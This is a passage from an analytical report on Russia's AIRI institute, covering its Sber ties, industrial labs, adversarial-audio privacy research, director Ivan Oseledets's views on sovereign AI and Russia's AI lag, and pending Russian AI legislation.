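Splitting the work into stages also lets errors accumulate. Suppose each of six stages is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no stage corrects an earlier one. The whole system would then be right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Agents that check one another's work could raise that figure considerably, which may be why the system has so many, but Oseledets didn't explain what each agent does.

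He gave no accuracy figure either, and AIRI's report has none for the assistant. A useful evaluation would compare the system's advice with real patients' eventual diagnoses, count the urgent cases it missed, and test it against GigaChat alone to see whether the extra agents help. Sber found the system good enough to deploy at SberHealth, which is some evidence of quality, but doesn't show that it is safe or better than a simpler assistant.

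### Consulting and the regional laboratories

AIRI now also sells its expertise. Oseledets told Vedomosti that companies expect a finished product while scientists usually have a prototype, and that somebody has to close the gap. AIRI's consultants can judge how good a model is, where a method stops working and whether it suits a company's problem. The institute is developing this consulting arm with Sber's GigaAcademy, which connects companies and scientists.

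The explanation is sensible, since many companies can't judge an AI supplier's promises themselves. However, the choice of partner creates an awkward incentive, because a client choosing between GigaChat and a rival model would be asking consultants who came through a Sber body. There is no evidence that AIRI has given biased advice, but a client would be wise to ask for the test results behind any recommendation.

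In July 2026 AIRI announced two industrial laboratories within two weeks of each other. Sberbank is a partner in only the first, a joint venture with AIRI and Ural Federal University at the university's institute of radio electronics and information technology. AIRI told CNews that this laboratory would combine basic research in machine learning with the practical problems of industrial companies, then validate the technology and test it in pilot projects.

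The second laboratory is at Novosibirsk State University, and Sberbank isn't a party to it. Novosibirsk News reported that it would have eight staff, five from AIRI and three from the university, along with 20 to 30 undergraduates. They will work on fault diagnosis for industrial equipment, models that obey the laws of physics, generative AI for science and medicine, robot swarm control, and industrial data analysis. The laboratory plans to have software prototypes after one year and working prototypes of the technology after three. Igor Solodov, who heads it, said the university chose AIRI because the institute works only on AI. Possible partners include mining, manufacturing and biotechnology companies.

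The two laboratories have much the same purpose, which suggests that Sberbank's involvement isn't the only reason for AIRI's turn towards industry. Still, years of Sber's backing may have shaped the institute's interest in such work. The Novosibirsk laboratory is also only a small test of AIRI's freedom to find other partners, because its five AIRI staff are about 2% of the 266 employees listed on the institute's website.

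### Does Sber steer the research?

Oseledets has a good argument for working closely with companies. He told Vedomosti that industrial AI needs more than an archive of data, because researchers also need to understand how a specialist makes decisions, allows for constraints, and makes and corrects mistakes. An academic team can't easily learn that without access to the people doing the job. The medical project fits his argument, since its most valuable data came from watching doctors reason.

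The objection is that whoever provides the access and the money can also decide which problems are worth solving. This worry is reasonable because, under its own rules, AIRI expects studies in its "applied AGI" programme to have a customer. A scientist with a good idea but no customer would struggle to meet that standard, and Sber is the most readily available customer.

Sber doesn't appear to steer most of AIRI's research. AIRI's 2024 report presents one "main result" and 16 "major results", and only three of these 17 entries mention a Sber company or product: the medical project, BABILong and the work on emotions. The others include work on brain signals, drug molecules, robot navigation and the theory of training agents. AIRI's later work on the Tyrtyshnikov conjecture is even further from a bank's immediate needs.

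This count probably understates Sber's influence. AIRI's research on recommending products and recognising faces on phones could be useful to a bank with many online services, even if the report doesn't say so. Sber's project was also featured most prominently, as part of the year's only main result. But even if the true share were double, most of the headline results would still have no obvious customer at Sber.

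Sber also has a reason to let AIRI's scientists choose their own problems. In its summary of 2025, published by the AI Alliance, the bank listed 440 papers from Sber and AIRI combined among its research achievements, without giving separate figures. Nearly half appeared in leading international journals and conference proceedings. A good AIRI paper on any subject therefore adds to the bank's reputation, and scientists tend to write better papers about problems they chose.

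Scientific freedom requires that researchers can choose their subjects and publish results their backer dislikes. AIRI deserves modest credit for reporting in BABILong a weakness in GigaChat's handling of long texts, though the finding did Sber little harm because leading foreign models had similar trouble. Publishing the medical assistant's error rate would be a harder test, because a high rate could drive patients away from SberHealth. AIRI has given no figures for it.

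## What AIRI's leaders say about AI safety and Russian AI policy

In remarks that Russian media reported between June and October 2026, Ivan Oseledets talked mostly about science, education and Russia's place in the AI race. He has a fairly complete argument for why Russia should train its own models, but the reported remarks contain much less about the dangers of AI.

### Statements on risk

A brief search found no public statement by Oseledets or AIRI's laboratory heads on human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, or a pause in AI development. The search could easily have missed a lecture or a Telegram post, so they may have commented on these subjects, and the lack of results doesn't show what they think.

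Senior Russians do discuss the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published a Telegram post titled "On AI and the end of the world". According to Lenta.ru's summary, he thinks fears about AI are real but the prospect of it destroying humanity is hazy.

Oseledets spoke at an international youth festival in Yekaterinburg at about the same time. According to Regions.ru, which relayed a TASS report, he said AI would let a research group match the output of a huge institute of five years ago. New aircraft and medicines take at least ten years to develop, and he thought AI could make both much faster. He expected it to help scientists rather than replace them. These remarks were about research and don't show what he thinks about the risk of extinction from AI.

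The one clear statement on misuse comes from Oleg Rogov, who heads AIRI's group on reliable and secure systems. prog.world's *New AI model introduced to combat voice fraud* quotes him as warning that attackers keep improving their tools and that synthetic voices are already very hard to tell from real ones. The warning is reasonable, but Rogov gave it while presenting a new product for detecting fake voices, probably in September 2024. AIRI said that its team and one from MTUCI, a Moscow telecommunications university, had based the product on AASIST, a detector that South Korean and French scientists published in 2021 and that no longer worked well against newer voice generators.

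### Rogov's group and the voice tool

Rogov trained as a radiophysicist and has taught since 2019 in Oseledets's group at Skoltech. Since March 2025 he has also run a joint laboratory of AIRI and MTUCI. Startup Village's *Oleg Rogov* gives it two English names, "Safe AI Lab" and "Secure Artificial Intelligence Laboratory". The Russian word безопасный means both "safe" and "secure", so English readers can easily mistake a security laboratory for one that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

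Oleg Rogov's group studies attacks on neural networks, theft of data and models, digital watermarks and the detection of fakes. UNIDO's *Oleg Rogov*, a profile for a United Nations industrial forum in December 2024, describes his field as "Trustworthy AI and XAI" in medicine and industry. XAI is explainable AI, the attempt to show why a model gave a particular answer.

One good example of the group's work is its 2025 tool for protecting voice recordings. A speaker-recognition system turns a recording into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored lists of known speakers, and names the most similar speaker. For example, a recording of Anna might have a similarity of 0.8 to her stored voice and 0.3 to Boris's. Hiding her requires adding a sound that pushes the first figure below the second but is quiet enough that listeners don't mind.

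Karimov, Varlamov and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Loss-Enhanced Universal Adversarial Patches for Sustainable Speaker Privacy*, looked for one such sound that would work for every speaker. Their patch lasts 0.2 seconds and repeats until the recording ends. In symbols, x is the recording, δ the repeated patch, f the network that produces the numbers, eₖ the stored list for speaker k, and ρ the similarity. The patch works if

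argmaxₖ ρ(f(x + δ), eₖ) ≠ argmaxₖ ρ(f(x), eₖ),

which means that the best match changes once the patch is there.

They trained it on about 61,000 recordings with two penalties. The first grows with the similarity between the original and the altered recording. The second, which is new, keeps the patch discreet by penalizing each step to a louder sample, but not a step to a quieter one on the same side of zero. A step from 0.002 to 0.007 adds e^0.005 − 1, or about 0.005, to the penalty, and the reverse step adds nothing. The older approach penalizes loudness everywhere.

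The team then tried the patch on 10,000 recordings of people who were not in the training data. The comparison includes a 2024 method by Hanina and colleagues:

| Method | Recogniser fooled | Sound quality (−0.5 to 4.5) | Word error rate in automatic transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| New penalty | 75.7% | 2.68 | 52.6% |
| Older loudness penalty | 74.8% | 2.48 | 94.1% |
| Hanina and colleagues | 67.9% | 2.74 | 73.2% |

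The new penalty gives a better balance than the older one, and hides the speaker more often than Hanina's method, with slightly worse sound quality. It also works well on longer recordings. www1.ru's *Voice anti-theft technology on the Internet developed at AIRI Institute* (2025) reported that protected recordings remain suitable for transcription, but a word error rate of 52.6% means about one mistake for every two words, and few people would call that transcript usable. The test used the base version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and a stronger recogniser might make fewer mistakes. Karimov and colleagues give no error rate for the untouched recordings, so the patch may not have caused all the mistakes.

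www1.ru also credited the tool with protection against deepfakes, meaning here cloned voices. The experiments didn't test voice cloning. They tested whether one recognition model, the same one that guided the training, could name the speaker, and it still could in about a quarter of cases.

Karimov and colleagues also found that the recogniser still places different protected recordings of one person close together. Someone who collects Anna's protected recordings could probably tell that they share a speaker, even without knowing it is Anna. Once one recording is linked to her name, the others can be too. A teacher who posts lectures under her own name would therefore get little privacy from the protection.

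Rogov's group works on defence as well as attack, which is normal for a security group. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), including Rogov and Oseledets, tried to guarantee that small additions to a recording cannot change the recogniser's answer. Their method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many copies of a recording with random noise added and combines the answers. If the answers agree by a wide enough margin, the researchers can prove that no added sound below a certain strength would change the combined result. A bank that identifies customers by voice would want such a guarantee, though a blogger concerned about privacy would want the recogniser to fail.

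This is trustworthy AI, which aims to make systems reliable, explainable and hard to attack. AI safety is wider and also covers serious harm from systems that people can no longer control. The two overlap, since an advanced model's safeguards help little if a carefully chosen input can defeat them, and explaining a language model's reasoning could help catch it deceiving its users. But neither of these voice projects tests whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, hides its aims or resists correction. An institute whose director writes of "bringing AGI closer" would have good reason to study those questions too.

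### The case for sovereign AI

In his October 2026 interview with Vedomosti, Oseledets argued for sovereign AI, a country's ability to build and run its own models without depending on foreign suppliers. He said Russia should own the technology for making models because access to foreign ones may disappear and because further progress requires knowing how to build them. He hopes that Russia's school of mathematics and physics can make up for having fewer resources.

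AIRI's worry about access is understandable, because US sanctions bar American companies from serving it. But nobody can take back a model that users have already downloaded. If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions of Qwen, every Russian copy would keep working. AIRI's researchers rely on this themselves, since CADENA and OCC-RAG both started from Alibaba's open models. Oseledets still has a point, because those copies would fall behind newer models, but the damage would be gradual and leave time to respond. A cut-off in processors looks more dangerous, because the OCC-RAG team trained on Nvidia chips, and Russian models that need American hardware are sovereign only as long as that hardware lasts.

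He is also right that using a model doesn't teach anyone to build one. A company that sends questions to a chatbot learns nothing about choosing training data or keeping a long training run stable. Retraining an open model, as the CADENA team did, teaches a good deal more, though still not how to make the original. But this proves little, because a country doesn't have to match China to keep the skill. It can do so with a few teams that train decent models from scratch, as Sber's GigaChat developers already do.

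The argument is weakest in moving from mathematics to competitiveness. Asked where Russian researchers can compete with the leading laboratories, Oseledets told Vedomosti "in all" areas. He singled out faster computation, compression and compact architectures, and also mentioned optimisation, Bayesian methods and hyperbolic geometry, which suits data that branches like a family tree. Even excellent Russian work in these areas may not narrow the gap, because competitors can use the same methods. If a Russian team publishes a way to train a model with half the computing power, a Chinese company with ten times as many processors can use it too and keep its advantage.

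China is also strong in this kind of efficiency, so Russia would be trying to catch up in the area where China does best. InternetUA's *Китай може обійти США в розвитку штучного інтелекту до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian article, summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that American companies will keep their lead in the most powerful models, while China's main advantage will be running models cheaply through deep software optimisation.

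Oseledets's more modest argument, for small models, is stronger. He told Vedomosti that models of a given size keep improving. A hospital or factory can get a lot from a small Russian model that does one job well, which is a good reason to fund AIRI whether or not Russia ever catches up in AI.

### How far behind Russia is

In the same interview, Oseledets estimated that China was about half a year behind the United States and Russia several months behind China. Vedomosti summarized his opinion in its introduction as being that Russia could reach parity with China by the end of 2027, but this forecast is not among his quoted answers on the subject. He may have attached conditions that the summary leaves out.

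The interview ran in the newspaper's partner section but has a journalist's byline and no advertising label, so it is unclear whether anyone paid for it. The questions are friendly, and nobody asked him for the evidence behind his estimates. The editing was also careless, as a note inserted into his answer about CADENA, AIRI's system for reconstructing machine parts, wrongly describes it as a brand of cables and digital television equipment.

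His figure for China is plausible. In October 2026 the Russian daily Izvestia ran an article whose headline put China nearly level with the United States on AI metrics. But a narrowing gap makes Russia's task harder, because China, the country it hopes to catch, is gaining on the United States. In July Izvestia had taken the gloomier view that hardly anyone was likely to catch the Americans and Chinese and that other countries would have to adapt.

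The estimate for Russia is harder to check, and Oseledets cited no ranking. A proper test would be independent and compare GigaChat with the newest Chinese models on many kinds of task. Sber's own figures are only limited evidence. They show GigaChat 2 MAX, from early 2025, nearly matching DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, on MERA, which fits a lag of a few months. But MERA is in Russian, where GigaChat should be at its best, and the gap may well have been wider in programming or mathematics. Sber's comparison of GigaChat 4 with Qwen 3.5 has the same limitation.

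The interview took place about 15 months before the end of 2027. If Russia was four months behind China at the time, reaching parity by then would mean covering in 15 months what China covers in 19, or moving about 27% faster. If the true lag was a year, Russia would have to move 80% faster. Oseledets gave no figures for Russian computing power, and he speaks of having to manage with fewer resources. His forecast therefore depends on a large and lasting advantage in method, and nothing he cited shows such an advantage at the scale of a foundation model.

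His main evidence of momentum is the growth of the field. At the Yekaterinburg festival, Vesti reported, he estimated that the number of AI researchers in Russia had "probably" grown about tenfold since 2021, and credited a government programme of that year to support AI research centres.

He also told Vedomosti that Russia is among the leaders in practical applications of AI, citing its mass adoption in medicine. This may be true even if the forecast of parity is wrong, because a country can be good at using AI while lagging in foundation models. But he did not compare Russia with other countries, and wide use of medical AI does not necessarily mean better treatment.

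### Law 243-FZ and the draft on safe use

Russian law now favours the kind of AI development Oseledets wants. The main provisions of Federal Law 243-FZ, on support for the development of AI, took effect on 1 September 2026. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, the law sets rules for large foundation models, provides for state support, and sets out an approach to "sovereign" and "national" AI. In October the digital ministry was preparing six decrees to specify the details.

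If a model has to be Russian from the first training step to count as sovereign, CADENA and OCC-RAG presumably wouldn't qualify. A looser definition that accepted Russian retraining and Russian servers would suit AIRI much better.

A second text, on the safe use of AI systems, was still an expert draft in October. It would create a register of trusted AI systems, let people refuse to deal with an AI in certain cases, and require a human to review significant decisions. It also covers liability for AI mistakes. These provisions concern ordinary products and their users, such as a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis.

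The companies that Rossiyskaya Gazeta consulted were wary of heavy rules. Valentin Malykh, who runs language-model development at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, said leading new models now appear every week, while a bill took about half a year to get through the last parliament. Denis Astafyev, a financial-technology entrepreneur, wanted rules to depend on risk, with monitoring and repeated checks in medicine but not for a program that designs greeting cards. Sergei Karpovich of the IT company T1 preferred a law that sets broad principles and leaves technical requirements to secondary rules, which officials can update more easily.

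Karpovich's proposal addresses much of Malykh's complaint, because a law that assigns responsibility needn't change with every new model. The newspaper's own concern, that large companies can afford audits and lawyers but small developers can't, is harder to address. Sber would be among the companies best able to pay.

The ministry also wants more power. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) describes a draft decree that would make the ministry the single centre of control over AI. Draft laws and government acts on AI would pass through it. The ministry's documents cite risks to life and health if AI develops without state control. It put the preliminary cost to developers, service owners and operators at nearly 3 billion roubles, and rejected an attempt by business lobbyists to exempt online marketplaces. "Safety" in these plans includes the security of both the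 state and the public, so the ministry could call a system safe because it protects people, because officials can control it, or both.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted five companies on the new rules but nobody from AIRI. It is unclear whether Oseledets or his colleagues have commented elsewhere. Oseledets could do so through his seat on the AI Alliance's science council. A register of trusted systems would also create work for people who can test them, as Rogov's group does.

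### Sanctions, emigration and education

Oseledets wants national models but thinks science should be international. He told Vedomosti that Russian researchers are not isolated, although sanctions often hinder them and go against the ideals of science. He added that not all of his foreign colleagues support the restrictions. He wants Russia to hold its own conferences and invite foreigners when conferences abroad are closed to Russians. He also thinks researchers should keep publishing and stay in contact. He cited NTIRE 2026, an international image-processing competition, as an example of continuing cooperation. Researchers from AIRI and a Russian Academy of Sciences institute helped organise its contest on predicting where people look in a video.

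The two aims are compatible, because a country can train its own models and still publish its methods. Open science does make it harder for Russia to gain a lead through clever mathematics, since others can read the papers. But Russia has probably gained far more from open foreign research than it has given away. AIRI, for example, uses Qwen.

He said only briefly of emigration that some people leave and always have. His own examples suggest a larger loss. To show the influence of Russian research, he named Yury Kuratov, Aydar Bulatov and Mikhail Burtsev, who worked together on BABILong, a benchmark for long texts. The BABILong paper lists Burtsev at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. One case doesn't show how many researchers have left, and Burtsev still works with colleagues in Russia, but a scientist in London doesn't add much to Russia's ability to build its own models.

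Oseledets also speaks about education, usually as dean of the AI faculty at Moscow State University. In June 2026 he told RIA Novosti, a state news agency, that children could start using AI at about ten. He said that some awareness and analytical thinking begin to form at that age, as the prefrontal cortex develops. He thought AI could develop children's imagination and suggested that teachers work out ways to use it for children's benefit. He gave the age as an impression ("it seems to me"), and his reasoning doesn't support a firmer claim. The prefrontal cortex develops from infancy into the twenties, which gives no particular reason to choose ten, and his field is numerical mathematics.

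His most startling remark is probably milder than it sounded. In September Nakanune.ru ran a headline that a Moscow State University dean had declared knowledge unimportant, and attributed to him the view that the mass use of AI had made it so. Tatar-inform, relaying TASS, reported his comments more fully. He said that common sense and the ability to set tasks and ask good questions are becoming more valuable, because AI is good at going through options but struggles without an initial idea. He added that beginners can start with practice, by building websites or apps with the new tools, but anyone who wants to develop new methods or models needs more fundamental knowledge.

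He may also have used the blunter words, but according to the fuller account he was talking about how to get started with AI, and he made an exception for the people he trains. His plans for the faculty fit that account. He told Vedomosti that students will combine fundamental subjects with programming from the start and join research projects in their first years.
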